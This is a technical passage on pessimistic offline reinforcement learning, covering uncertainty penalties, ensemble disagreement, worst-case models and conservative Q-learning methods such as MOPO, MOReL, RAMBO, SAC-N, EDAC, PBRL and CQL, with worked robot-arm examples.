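The penalty must be a *ξ-uncertainty quantifier*, which means that, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the collection of the dataset, every estimate in item 1 is within Γ_h(s, a) of the correct figure for all states, actions and steps at once. MOPO has a similar requirement, but it applies to the error in the whole distribution of next states, while this one applies only to the error in the estimated value, a single number.

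When the penalty meets this requirement, the policy's loss compared with the optimal policy π* is at most

2 · Σₕ E_π*[ Γ_h(s_h, a_h) ]

E_π* averages over the states and actions that the optimal policy really visits. To prove this, Jin and colleagues define ι_h(s, a) as the correct figure minus the algorithm's estimate, so that a negative ι means overestimation. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate, they show that

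loss ≤ − Σₕ E_π̂[ ι_h ] + Σₕ E_π*[ ι_h ]

The sum over the learned policy π̂ is the dangerous one because π̂ favors actions whose estimates happen to be too high. This is the optimizer's curse, which Jin and colleagues call *spurious correlation*. Subtracting Γ makes every ι zero or positive, so this sum can no longer add to the loss. It also keeps every ι below 2Γ, which limits the sum over π*. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same result for discounted tasks but warn that the approach has failed in practice because it lacked good uncertainty estimates.

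For some problems, Jin and colleagues can write the penalty down. When rewards and transitions are linear in d known features φ(s, a), they use

Γ_h(s, a) = β · √( φ(s, a)ᵀ · Λ_h⁻¹ · φ(s, a) )

The matrix Λ_h is the sum of φφᵀ over the records of step h, plus the identity matrix, and β is a scale factor. The square root is small when many records have similar features. If the features only identify the state-action pair, the square root equals 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of records of that pair at step h. When the dataset covers the optimal policy's path, the total loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded runs. The number of records elsewhere doesn't affect the bound.

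Jin and colleagues also prove a limit on what any method can achieve. For every algorithm, there is a linear problem and a way of collecting data for which the expected ratio of its loss to the summed square roots along the optimal path is at least some fixed constant. Their upper bound on pessimism's loss is the same sum multiplied by 2β, so they call pessimism *minimax optimal*, meaning that no algorithm does substantially better in the worst case. The gap between the two bounds can still be large, because β grows in proportion to d·H, which is 5,000 for 50 features and 100 steps. The result therefore describes how the loss depends on the data much better than it predicts the size of the loss.

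The theorem holds even if whoever collected the data chose actions arbitrarily or changed strategy along the way. But it requires that the next state and reward depend only on the recorded state and action. If operators used a gentle grip whenever a cup was wet and the logs did not record wetness, the penalty could shrink to almost nothing while the estimate stayed wrong.

### Why greedy and optimistic rules can also be optimal

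Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, prove that optimism, like pessimism, is minimax optimal in a bandit with fixed data. An optimistic agent adds a term like Γ to its value estimates. Agents that can practice often do this so that they try unfamiliar actions and learn about them. That reason doesn't apply offline, where the agent will never learn from the result.

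They study rules that pick the option with the highest value of

average reward + α/√n

where n is the option's number of records. A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, α = 0 gives the *greedy* rule that picks the highest average, and a positive α gives an optimistic one. For any given numbers of records, all these rules have the same worst-case loss up to a logarithmic factor, as long as α is not too far from zero in either direction. No rule of any kind can do much better.

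In the example of the two grips, the optimistic rule picks B because adding the margin gives B a higher figure than A. The greedy rule also picks B, while the pessimistic rule picks A. Suppose A's true value is 0.6. If B's is 0.9, the pessimistic rule does 0.3 worse than the other two, and if B's is 0.3, it does 0.3 better. Each rule's worst case depends on the true value of the option with the fewest records, and four tries are too few to rule out either value for B.

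No rule comes close to the best possible result on every problem, either. For two options with normally distributed rewards, Xiao and colleagues show that every rule has some problem on which another minimax-optimal rule does far better. The ratio between their losses grows without limit as records accumulate.

Choosing pessimism therefore requires a further criterion. Xiao and colleagues propose comparing the loss on each problem with how hard it is to estimate the best option's value from the data, even for someone who already knows which option is best. If B is the better grip, its value is hard to estimate from four tries, so missing it counts little against an agent. If A is better, 400 tries give a good estimate of its value, so picking B counts much more. By this standard, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, whereas the losses of the greedy and optimistic rules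 can be arbitrarily large relative to the difficulty.

This also explains how both optimality results can be true. Jin and colleagues divide the loss by the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path, which also gives less weight to losses when the data cover the best policy poorly. Xiao and colleagues' first result uses the plain loss. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* favors pessimism by considering only problems in which the best option has at least a certain share of the data. Where pessimism wins, it does so because the criterion gives little or no weight to problems in which the best option is poorly documented.

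Whether that is reasonable depends on where the data came from. Logs from a competent controller usually contain many records of a good option, which the pessimistic rule needs. The optimistic rule needs many records of the bad options so that it can rule them out. If the old controller tried only bad grips, the pessimistic rule would choose the best of them, even though it would make more sense to try something else, as the optimistic rule would.

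Xiao and colleagues estimate how often each situation arises by choosing at random which options are well documented. With ten options, five of them well documented, the pessimistic rule has a better guarantee (a lower upper bound on its loss) than the optimistic rule in at least 99.6 percent of cases, compared with only 50 percent when there are two options. Their simulations of actual losses show the same pattern. With two options, the pessimistic and optimistic rules each do best on half of the problems, and as the number of options grows, the pessimistic rule does best on nearly all of them.

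Even someone who wants protection against the worst case may not want the policy with the highest lower bound. Jiang and Xie distinguish between maximizing the worst-case return and minimizing the worst-case *regret*, which is the shortfall from the best policy. Suppose that, with 90 percent confidence, the return is between 0.53 and 0.67 for grip A and between 0.07 and 1 for grip B. Always choosing A maximizes the worst-case return, but its worst-case regret is 0.47, which occurs if the return is 0.53 for A and 1 for B. Choosing A 56 percent of the time and B otherwise reduces the worst-case regret to 0.26. An agent could also maximize its worst-case improvement over a reference policy, such as the old controller. If the real environment is among the possibilities the agent considers, the new policy never has a lower expected return than the reference. Jiang and Xie treat the choice among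 these aims as a matter of preference, which cannot be settled from the data.

### A bound on average reward, not on disasters

The lower bound applies to expected return, so a high bound doesn't rule out rare failures. Suppose the logs contain a million tries each of a slow grip and a fast one, with a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for a failed grip and −10 for a broken cup. The slow grip never breaks a cup but succeeds in only 80 percent of tries, so its average reward is 0.80. The fast grip succeeds in 99 percent of tries and breaks the cup in the other 1 percent, so its average reward is 0.89. With so many records, the penalties are close to zero and the pessimistic agent chooses the fast grip. Over a hundred cups, it has a 63 percent chance of breaking at least one.

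The agent has an accurate estimate of how often the fast grip breaks cups and has correctly calculated that the grip is worth using despite the breakage, so more caution about its model wouldn't change the choice.

The confidence level in Jin and colleagues' theorem, 1 − ξ, is also easy to misread. It is a probability over the collection of the dataset. If ξ is 0.05, the penalties are valid for at least 95 percent of the datasets that the same process could produce. This does not mean that the policy avoids failure in 95 percent of its runs. If the penalties are invalid for the dataset that was collected, the theorem guarantees nothing about any run, and every robot that uses the policy inherits the same mistake.

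The guarantee is also relative to the best policy that the data cover, so a policy can be nearly as good as that one and still be too poor to use. Steier advises engineers whose data have poor coverage to hold off on deploying a new policy until they can collect more data.

Finally, subtracting a penalty discourages uncertain steps but does not forbid them. Even at λ = 99, an estimated error of 0.02 reduces a step's reward by only 1.98, and the planner will still choose that step if it leads to states where the model predicts enough extra reward. Yu and colleagues see this as an advantage over MOReL, a similar method that ends a simulated run once uncertainty passes a threshold, because their agent can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. If the penalty covers the error, taking those risks is sound on average.

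In practice, the penalty weight λ is often tuned. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the error estimate they use in practice has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave λ for the user to choose. With λ = 5, a step with an estimated error of 0.1 receives a penalty of 0.5, which a predicted reward of 1 outweighs. If that reward depends on a false prediction, such as that a cup is still in the gripper, the agent will take the step anyway. An engineer who needs to keep the arm out of some region regardless of the predicted reward has to impose that limit separately.

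## Penalizing plans where learned models disagree

MOPO's theorem requires an estimate u(s, a) that is at least as large as the model's error everywhere, but a neural network does not provide one. The usual substitute is an *ensemble*, a set of networks trained on the same logs. When the networks' predictions disagree, the agent treats the model as unreliable and lowers the score of any plan that relies on those predictions.

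### How an ensemble comes to disagree

Each network in the ensemble takes a state and an action and returns a normal distribution over the next state and reward. For every number it predicts, it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training adjusts the weights of network i to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. For a single predicted number y, this means minimizing

sum over the records of [ (y − μᵢ(s, a))² / σᵢ(s, a)² + ln σᵢ(s, a)² ]

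The first term penalizes errors, but less where the network predicts a wide spread. The second term stops the network from predicting a wide spread everywhere. If the logs contain many records of nearly the same state and action, the best σᵢ² is the mean squared error there, so the network learns how random the outcome is.

The networks differ only by chance. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2020) started each network from different random weights and trained it on the records in a different order. Some engineers also give each network its own random resample of the records. Where there are many records, the networks agree because they all have to fit the same outcomes. Far from the data, the training objective doesn't make them agree, and each prediction depends on the network's starting weights and how it happens to extend the pattern.

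For straight-line models, we can calculate how disagreement grows away from the data. Suppose 100 records show how far a cup shifts when the gripper closes on it. The closing speeds average 3 centimeters a second with a standard deviation of 1, and the shift includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1 millimeter. If we fit a line to each of many such datasets, the predictions at speed x have a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(1 + (x − 3)²) millimeters. That is 0.1 at a speed of 3, 0.22 at 5, and 3.7 at 40. But the disagreement can be much smaller than the error, because the lines differ by only a few millimeters at 40 even if the real gripper would knock the cup across the bin. Neural networks are more flexible and usually disagree more, though networks of the same design can make the same mistake.

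The spread of an ensemble has two sources:

total variance = average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

The average of the σᵢ² estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that would remain no matter how much data the agent had. The variance of the means reflects epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. This separation is rough because, far from the training data, σᵢ is as unreliable as μᵢ.

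A normal distribution can also be the wrong shape. If a certain grip leaves the cup 20 centimeters up half the time and on the floor the other half, the best-fitting normal distribution has a mean of 10 centimeters and a standard deviation of 10. Given enough records, every network will learn this same distribution, so the networks will agree, but simulated runs will often put the cup at heights where the real cup never is.

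### Four penalties

The penalties in common use draw on different parts of this spread. Yu and colleagues use the largest spread that any network predicts:

MOPO: u(s, a) = maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖_F

Σᵢ is the matrix of network i's predicted spreads, and the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. When the model predicts a single number, u is just the largest σᵢ. Kidambi and colleagues ignore the predicted spreads and measure the largest distance between two networks' means:

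MOReL: u(s, a) = maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖μᵢ(s, a) − μⱼ(s, a)‖

The *ensemble standard deviation* combines both sources:

u(s, a) = √( average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ )

A fourth method, MOBILE, measures disagreement about value. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute the value target separately under each network and penalize the inconsistency. Let Vᵢ(s, a) be the average Q-value of the next state and action when network i predicts the next state. With the reward known, the penalized target is

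MOBILE: target = r + γ · (average of the Vᵢ) − β · (standard deviation of the γVᵢ)

where β sets the weight of the penalty.

These penalties can rank two situations in opposite orders. Suppose five networks predict where along a line a cup will stop. On a wet surface with many records in the training data, all five predict a mean of 10 millimeters and a standard deviation of 5 millimeters. On an unfamiliar surface, their means are 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 millimeters, and each predicts a standard deviation of 1 millimeter.

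| Penalty, before weighting | Wet but well documented | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 5 | 1 |
| MOReL | 0 | 12 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 5 | 4.4 |
| MOBILE, if value falls by 0.1 per millimeter | 0 | 0.42 |
| MOBILE, if every position is worth the same | 0 | 0 |

MOPO's penalty is five times as large on the wet surface, where the model is accurate, as on the unfamiliar one. The penalty can still work if the predicted σᵢ also increase with distance from the training data, but the training objective does not ensure this. Yu and colleagues wanted an estimate that covered both kinds of uncertainty, and they took the maximum over the networks to be more conservative.

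If thousands of records show how often a cup slips, the expected return already accounts for the slips, and penalizing their randomness as well only makes the agent avoid risk. But random outcomes take more records to learn, so a wide predicted spread is some evidence of error. A penalty on that spread would also flag the cup in mid-air, which MOReL's penalty would miss because the networks agree.

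The last two rows of the table show the reason for MOBILE. Sun and colleagues argue that penalties based on the next state only loosely bound the error in the value target, which is the error that matters. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (Guo, Shao and Geng, 2022) similarly argues that the agent has no reason to avoid an action if the models disagree about the next state but everything would go the same way afterwards. But MOBILE's penalty depends on the learned Q-values, and it disappears if they wrongly rate all positions as equal.

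Computing a value target under each network also requires sampling, which adds noise. Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024), in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the sampling with a calculation that passes the mean and variance of the predicted next state through the Q-network layer by layer, treating each layer's output as normally distributed. Over twelve D4RL tasks, their method's final score averaged 79.5, about the same as MOBILE's 79.8. Their method learned faster, averaging 70.5 over the whole of training, compared with 67.7 for MOBILE.

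Another option is to improve the model. *VIPO* (2026) describes the usual uncertainty estimates as potentially unreliable and trains a more accurate model using feedback from value estimates.

### From the penalty to a policy

MOPO builds on MBPO (model-based policy optimization), a method for agents that can practice. With the penalty added, the procedure is:

1. Train the ensemble on the logs.
2. Pick a recorded state at random and let the current policy act in the model for k steps, drawing each next state from one of the networks.
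3. Replace each predicted reward r̂ with r̂ − λu(s, a).
4. Add these simulated steps to a pool, and update the policy and its Q-values on a mixture of simulated and recorded steps.
5. Return to item 2 with the new policy. The ensemble stays as it is, because there are no new data.

MOBILE leaves the rewards alone and subtracts its penalty from the value targets in item 4.

Item 2 produces *branched rollouts*, simulated runs that branch off from recorded ones and are kept short because errors accumulate. The starting states come from all parts of the logs, so the arm can practice setting a cup down without first going through the reach and the lift in simulation. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) used rollouts of two or five steps and found that performance was sensitive to the length.

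Short rollouts of k steps have two drawbacks. The policy can train only on states within k steps of a recorded one, and a Q-value has to estimate the rewards after the last simulated step. If that estimate is too high, the policy can learn to choose poor actions even when the simulated steps are accurate.

The penalty also affects which rollouts the agent collects. A policy trained to avoid states where the models disagree rarely visits them in simulation, so it learns little about whether they are worth the risk. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a small square world where the data cover only a diagonal strip and the high rewards lie beyond it. Estimated uncertainty rose with distance from the strip, and a policy trained with MOPO never reached the high rewards.

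Their remedy uses two policies. The first generates rollouts and receives the reward r + λu, where λu is a bonus for uncertainty. The method then rescores those rollouts with the usual penalty and trains the second, final policy on them. In the square world, the final policy reached the high rewards and avoided the low ones. This result depends on the model being roughly right beyond the strip. If the model is wrong there, the extra rollouts give the agent more false experience, and only the penalty protects it.

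### Soft penalties and hard limits

MOPO reduces the reward as uncertainty grows, while MOReL uses a threshold. Kidambi and colleagues classify a state-action pair as unknown if the learned models' disagreement on it exceeds the threshold, and as known otherwise. The simulation proceeds normally from a known pair, but an unknown pair sends it to a state called HALT, which it cannot leave and where every step gives a large negative reward, −κ. They set the threshold at the mean disagreement over all the recorded pairs plus a tuned number of standard deviations.

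To compare the two rules, suppose the arm has a choice of two routes, each ten steps long. The safe route pays 1 at every step, with u = 0.1 each time. The other begins with an unfamiliar regrip that pays nothing and has u = 2, after which the arm can move two cups at once. The remaining nine steps pay 2 each, with u = 0.1. Without discounting, the scores are:

| Rule | Safe route | Route with the regrip |
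|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 | 18 |
| Soft penalty, λ = 1 | 9 | 15.1 |
| Soft penalty, λ = 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Hard threshold at u = 1 | 10 | halts at the first step |

With the soft penalty, the planner chooses the regrip at λ = 1 and the safe route at λ = 5, switching at about λ = 4.2. If the later steps gave more reward, it could choose the regrip at λ = 5 too. The hard threshold rules out the regrip however much reward the later steps give.

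The better choice depends on how often the regrip works. If a failure earns nothing for the rest of the run, the second route is better on average whenever the regrip succeeds more than 56 percent of the time, since 0.56 × 18 is about 10. Both rules rely on u, which measures spread, and on a number the engineer chose, and neither estimates the probability that the regrip will succeed.

The hard threshold also has a weakness because it ignores how uncertainty adds up across steps. A hundred steps with u = 0.9 each all pass a threshold of 1 without penalty, while the soft penalty at λ = 1 subtracts a total of 90. A small change in u can also reverse the agent's choice if it moves one step across the threshold.

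The soft penalty depends on the scale of u, which no theory determines. *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (2024) points out that ensemble uncertainty can vary so much in scale that settings transfer poorly even between similar tasks. A λ that makes the arm cautious with cups may have almost no effect with plates. MOReL's threshold adapts to the scale of disagreement in each dataset, but the number of standard deviations still needs tuning.

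Kidambi and colleagues also bound what the hard limit can cost. Let rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, let κ equal r_max, and suppose the model is exact on the known pairs and the planner finds the best policy within it. Then that policy falls short of the optimal policy π* by at most

[ 2·r_max / (1 − γ) ] · E[γ^T]

where T is the step at which π* would first enter an unknown pair. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, no shortfall can exceed 200. If π* enters unknown territory at step 300, the bound is about 10, but if it does so at step 10, the bound is 181 and guarantees almost nothing. They prove that, up to a logarithmic factor, no offline method can improve on this dependence in the worst case.

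### Penalties in a planner that searches as it goes

The methods so far use the model to train a policy and then set the model aside. An agent can instead keep the model and search for a plan before every action, an approach called *model-predictive control*. For a candidate sequence of H actions, the penalized score is

Σ from t = 0 to H − 1 of γᵗ · [ r̂(sₜ, aₜ) − λu(sₜ, aₜ) ] + γᴴ · V̂(s_H)

where V̂ is an estimate of the value of the last simulated state. A common search method draws, say, 500 random sequences and simulates each one. It keeps the 50 with the highest scores, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats this a few times. The arm then carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the real result and plans again.

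A planner computes u for the real situation at every step, so an engineer can make the arm stop, or call a person, when even the best plan is too uncertain. The engineer can also change λ without retraining. MOPO uses the penalty only during training, so if the arm ends up in a strange state, the policy still returns an action, without warning that the networks disagree about the action's outcome.

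One drawback is computing time. With 500 sequences of ten steps and five networks, one round of search takes 25,000 predictions. Searching so many candidates also reintroduces the optimizer's curse at every step.

A short horizon also changes the effect of a soft penalty. In the two-route example, with λ = 1 and no value estimate V̂ at the end, a planner that looks three steps ahead scores the safe route at 2.7 and the regrip at 1.8. At four steps, the scores are 3.6 and 3.7, so the planner rejects the regrip unless it looks at least four steps ahead. Adding V̂ solves this problem, but the penalties cover only the simulated steps, so errors in V̂ are not penalized.

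### The first results

Across the twelve D4RL datasets in Yu and colleagues' original experiments, MOPO's scores average 36.7, while those of MBPO, which lacks the penalty, average 23.5. The penalty did not help on every dataset. It raised the score from 9.7 to 63.3 on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data but lowered it from 56.0 to 23.7 on Hopper's, where simple imitation scored 111.9.

The MOPO paper also tested whether an agent could usefully go beyond its data. In one task, the data showed HalfCheetah learning to run, but the reward was changed to favor jumping. MOPO reached a return of 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best episode in the data. In the other, a four-legged robot that had learned to run straight ahead had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO reached 2,531, compared with 14 without the penalty and 2,312 for the best episode in the data. In both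 tasks the penalized agent did better than anything in its data, which an agent restricted to recorded behavior would struggle to do.

MOReL had the best average return in 12 of 20 settings, compared with 5 for the strongest earlier method. It led on every dataset for Hopper and for a four-legged robot, but on none for HalfCheetah. Planning in the same kind of model without the threshold did about as well as some earlier methods at first, but on Hopper and HalfCheetah performance could drop quickly after a few hundred updates. Kidambi and colleagues attribute this drop to model exploitation. With the threshold, learning was much steadier, and the return in the pessimistic model never greatly exceeded the return in the real environment.

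Later comparisons show that a method's score depends heavily on implementation and tuning. On the same version of the twelve D4RL datasets, Rigter and colleagues list an average score of 34.5 for MOPO, while Akgül and colleagues list 67.6. On Walker2d's medium data, they list −0.2 and 85.4. The 33-point gap between the two MOPO averages is far larger than the 12 points that separate MOBILE from MOPO in Akgül and colleagues' comparison, so small differences between penalties on this benchmark are weak evidence that one is better.

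### Planning against the worst plausible model

A reward penalty doesn't change the model's predictions. In simulation, the fast gripper still picks up the cup, but the agent earns less reward for it. Another approach changes the prediction so that the cup slips.

Rigter and colleagues' method, RAMBO, aims for the policy with the best return under the worst model that still fits the data:

π̂ = the policy that maximizes [ min over T̂ in M of J_T̂(π) ]

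M contains every model whose squared total variation distance from the best-fitting model, averaged over the recorded pairs, is at most some constant ξ. The average covers only those pairs, so a model in M can predict anything elsewhere. For example, it has to match the logs at 3 centimeters a second, but at 40 it can predict that the gripper drops every cup. If the real environment is in M, the minimum return over M is a lower bound on the true return, so this argument has the same form as the one for penalties.

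Nobody can search all of M, so RAMBO alternates between two kinds of update. One improves the policy in the current model. The other trains the model to reduce a combined loss:

loss = λ · V − average log-probability of the recorded outcomes

V is the policy's value in the model, and λ is now the weight on lowering it. To lower V, the update compares the value of each simulated outcome with the agent's estimate, using r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a). It makes outcomes that were better than estimated less probable and worse ones more probable. The second term of the loss keeps the model consistent with the logged data where records exist.

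RAMBO's main advantage is that it doesn't require uncertainty estimates, which can be unreliable. However, its alternating small updates may not find the worst model in M, so the lower bound holds for the ideal problem but not necessarily for the trained agent.

On the twelve D4RL datasets for walkers and runners, RAMBO averaged 68.9, compared with 57.9 for the same method without adversarial training. Rigter and colleagues chose the best of three settings for each dataset by testing in the simulator. When they chose using only the Q-values from training, the average was 65.5. On some datasets, the best setting was λ = 0, which means no pessimism. On six tasks in which a four-legged robot had to cross a maze, RAMBO scored a total of 67, compared with 378 for the best method without a world model. Rigter and colleagues suggest that agents trained in a model may be too aggressive and run into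 walls.

Guo and colleagues argue that planning for a single worst model can be needlessly cautious, because it ignores how probable that model is and how the policy would do under all the others. Their agent has a probability distribution over models. At each simulated step, it draws N candidate predictions and continues with the k-th worst. Setting N = k = 1 gives ordinary simulation with no pessimism, and raising N while keeping k = 1 moves the agent towards the worst case. With N = 10 and k = 2, the agent gives the most weight to models about 11 percent of the way up from the worst. The method beat the best earlier results in 9 of 18 D4RL settings without separate tuning for each task.

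### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the worst-case idea to an idealized agent with unlimited computing power. The agent keeps learning while it acts, so it is not an offline agent. It starts with a possibly infinite list of world models and a prior probability for each, which it updates by Bayes' rule as observations come in. It then takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a level β, and looks for the plan with the best expected reward under the worst of them. A β closer to 1 brings in more models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

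Such an agent would have little reason to try anything new, so it can hand control to a *mentor*, which may be a person or a policy that people already trust. It does this when its worst-case estimate of how well it would do is poor compared with what it thinks the mentor could achieve, and it learns from what happens while the mentor acts.

Cohen and Hutter prove two main results, assuming that the true world is among the agent's models. First, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. Second, if β is close enough to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent will not cause an event of a kind that has never happened before. The designers do not have to list the events they are worried about to get this second guarantee.

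The second result works because the list of models is so rich. Suppose no one has ever crushed a cup. The list contains the true model and a twin that makes the same predictions until someone crushes a cup, then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can distinguish the two before that happens, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. If the twin began with a thousandth of the true model's probability, it still has a thousandth of it. Even when these two are the only models left, an agent with β above about 0.999 has to consider the twin. An action that would crush a cup immediately is then worth nothing in the worst case, so the agent chooses something else or defers.

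This protection has limits. If an event takes a long description, its twin may have a tiny prior probability, and ruling out the event then requires a β even closer to 1. The protection also covers only unprecedented events, so it would no longer apply to crushing cups once the mentor had crushed one. Finally, the agent avoids new events that are harmless and useful, so an arm that has never seen stacked cups would leave the stacking to the mentor.

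Nobody can run this agent on a realistic problem, because it would have to compute the best plan against a vast list of models. An ensemble of five networks is a very small substitute for that list. All five fit the same logs, and nothing in their training pushes any of them to predict that something terrible follows the first crushed cup. If they all predict that the arm can carry on as before, the penalty for disagreement is close to zero.

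## Pessimism in the value estimate

An agent chooses actions by their Q-values, so lowering those values directly is another way to make it cautious. Most methods of this kind need no world model. They are designed to keep overestimates of unseen actions out of the Q-learning target r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the current policy would take in s′.

For small problems, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple remedy called *pessimistic Q-learning*, which runs ordinary Q-learning but subtracts a penalty at every update. With neural networks and continuous states, the penalty cannot use visit counts, so the methods below use substitutes.

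### The lowest of many estimates

Agents that can practice often train two Q-networks and use the lower of their two estimates in the target. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, raised the number of networks from two to N. They call the method SAC-N, after soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm it extends. Its target is

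target = r + γ · [ minⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′) − β·log π(a′|s′) ]

The last term comes from SAC and is a bonus for keeping the policy random. All N networks train towards this same target, and the policy trains to maximize the minimum of their estimates. Taking the minimum makes the method pessimistic about any state and action on which the networks disagree.

Suppose that in the logs, the arm lifted a cup, earned a reward of 0 and ended up holding the cup above the box. Four networks estimate the value of two possible next actions, lowering the cup slowly and throwing it. The arm often lowered cups slowly in the logs but never threw one.

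| Next action | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower slowly | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Throw | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With γ = 0.99 and the randomness bonus ignored, an agent with only network 4 would throw the cup, and its target for the lift would be 0.99 × 1.60 = 1.58. Averaging the networks' estimates is not enough, because throwing still looks better, with a target of 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.79. Taking the minimum of their estimates makes the agent lower the cup slowly, and the target is 0.99 × 0.68 = 0.67. If lowering the cup is really worth 0.70, the correct target is 0.69, so the minimum gives a slight underestimate.

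Now suppose the lift's current value is 0.65 and each update moves it a tenth of the way to the target. The value rises to 0.74 with network 4 alone but stays at about 0.65 with the minimum.

If the estimates were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, their expected minimum would be m − cσ, where c is about 0.56 for two networks, 1.54 for ten and 3.0 for 500. The optimizer's curse raises an estimate by the same multiples of σ that lower it here. The number of networks, N, therefore sets the amount of caution, much as λ does in a reward penalty, although c grows very slowly with N.

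With two networks, SAC averaged 16.2 over 18 D4RL datasets for walkers and runners. SAC-N averaged 84.5, but it needed 200 to 500 networks on some of the Hopper datasets. An earlier paper, *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), compared the values that agents predicted for their final policies with the returns those policies earned. On Hopper's medium data, the minimum of 20 networks' estimates was too high by about 885,000. Given how many networks SAC-N needed, 20 were probably too few for that task.

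An and colleagues traced the need for so many networks to the slopes of the Q-functions. Suppose all the networks agree on the value of a recorded closing speed, and all predict that value rises at the same rate as the speed increases. Their estimates will then still agree at a somewhat higher, unrecorded speed, and the minimum will barely penalize it. For a small step of size k away from a recorded action, in the direction w, the variance of the estimates is approximately

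k² · variance over j of (w · ∇ₐQⱼ)

where ∇ₐQⱼ is the slope of network j's estimate with respect to the action. If the slopes are identical, the variance is zero however many networks there are.

Their second method, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), adds a term to the training loss that makes the slopes differ:

loss = Σᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − target)² + [ η / (N − 1) ] · Σ over i ≠ j of cos(∇ₐQᵢ, ∇ₐQⱼ)

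The cosine is 1 when two slopes point in the same direction, and η sets the weight of the term. EDAC averaged 85.2 on the same 18 datasets and needed fewer than 50 networks on Hopper. It helped most on a small dataset of 5,000 steps in which people used a robot hand to turn a pen, scoring 52.1 compared with 9.5 for SAC-N. The extra disagreement comes from the training loss, not new evidence, so it makes the agent more cautious near the data without showing where its estimates are wrong.

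Taking the minimum separately for each action can also give a policy a lower value than any of the networks would. Suppose one network estimates the values of two grips as 1 and 0, another estimates them as 0 and 1, and the policy uses each grip half the time. Both networks give the policy a value of 0.5, but SAC-N gives it 0 because it uses the lowest estimate for each grip. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) replaces the separate minimums with a set of plausible values for all the actions together. SAC-N corresponds to a box-shaped set, which allows every action to have its worst value at once. A set containing only weighted averages of the networks' estimates would give 0.5 in this example.

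### Lowering the values of actions outside the data

The minimum changes the targets for recorded actions, but no target applies to an unseen action itself. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that penalizing only the recorded targets did not control the values of unseen actions. Their method, PBRL, therefore trains on two kinds of target. Let u(s, a) be the standard deviation of K Q-networks' estimates. For network k, the targets are

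recorded action: r + γ · [ Qₖ(s′, a′) − β_in · u(s′, a′) ]

sampled action: max( 0, Qₖ(s, a) − β_ood · u(s, a) )

For the second target, the method takes a recorded state and samples an action from the current policy. The logs may not contain the outcome of that action, so the target is the network's own estimate minus a penalty, which is β_ood times the standard deviation of the networks' estimates. In the example above, the standard deviation is 0.52 for throwing the cup and 0.014 for lowering it slowly. With β_ood = 1, network 4's target for throwing falls from 1.60 to 1.08, and its target for slow lowering falls only from 0.72 to 0.71.

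The first penalty seems to matter much less than the second. The best settings of β_in were between 0.0001 and 0.01, so a standard deviation of 1 reduced a recorded target by at most about 0.01. None of the alternatives to the second target worked reasonably well, including ordinary penalties on the size of the network's weights. Setting that target to zero for every sampled action made the agent too pessimistic.

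PBRL averaged 74.4 over 15 D4RL datasets, compared with 67.4 for conservative Q-learning. On Walker2d, Bai and colleagues found that the disagreement was smallest for recorded actions, slightly larger when they added a little noise to those actions, and much larger for random ones. They prove that the penalty is valid in problems with linear structure if the target for each unseen pair is correct. In practice, the agent has to use its own estimate as the target, so the proof does not cover the algorithm they ran.

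*Conservative Q-learning*, or CQL, lowers the values of unseen actions without estimating uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues add a term to the usual training loss:

loss = α · [ average Q(s, a) for a drawn from μ − average Q(s, a) for recorded a ] + ½ · average of (Q(s, a) − target)²

All the averages use recorded states. The distribution μ gives more weight to actions with high Q-values, which are the ones the policy would choose. In the most common version, the first average becomes ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a), a smooth approximation to the maximum. Training then lowers the values of the actions the policy favors and raises the values of the recorded actions.

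If Q is a table with one entry per state and action, we can find the result of this tug-of-war by setting the derivative of the loss to zero:

Q(s, a) = target − α · [ μ(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1 ]

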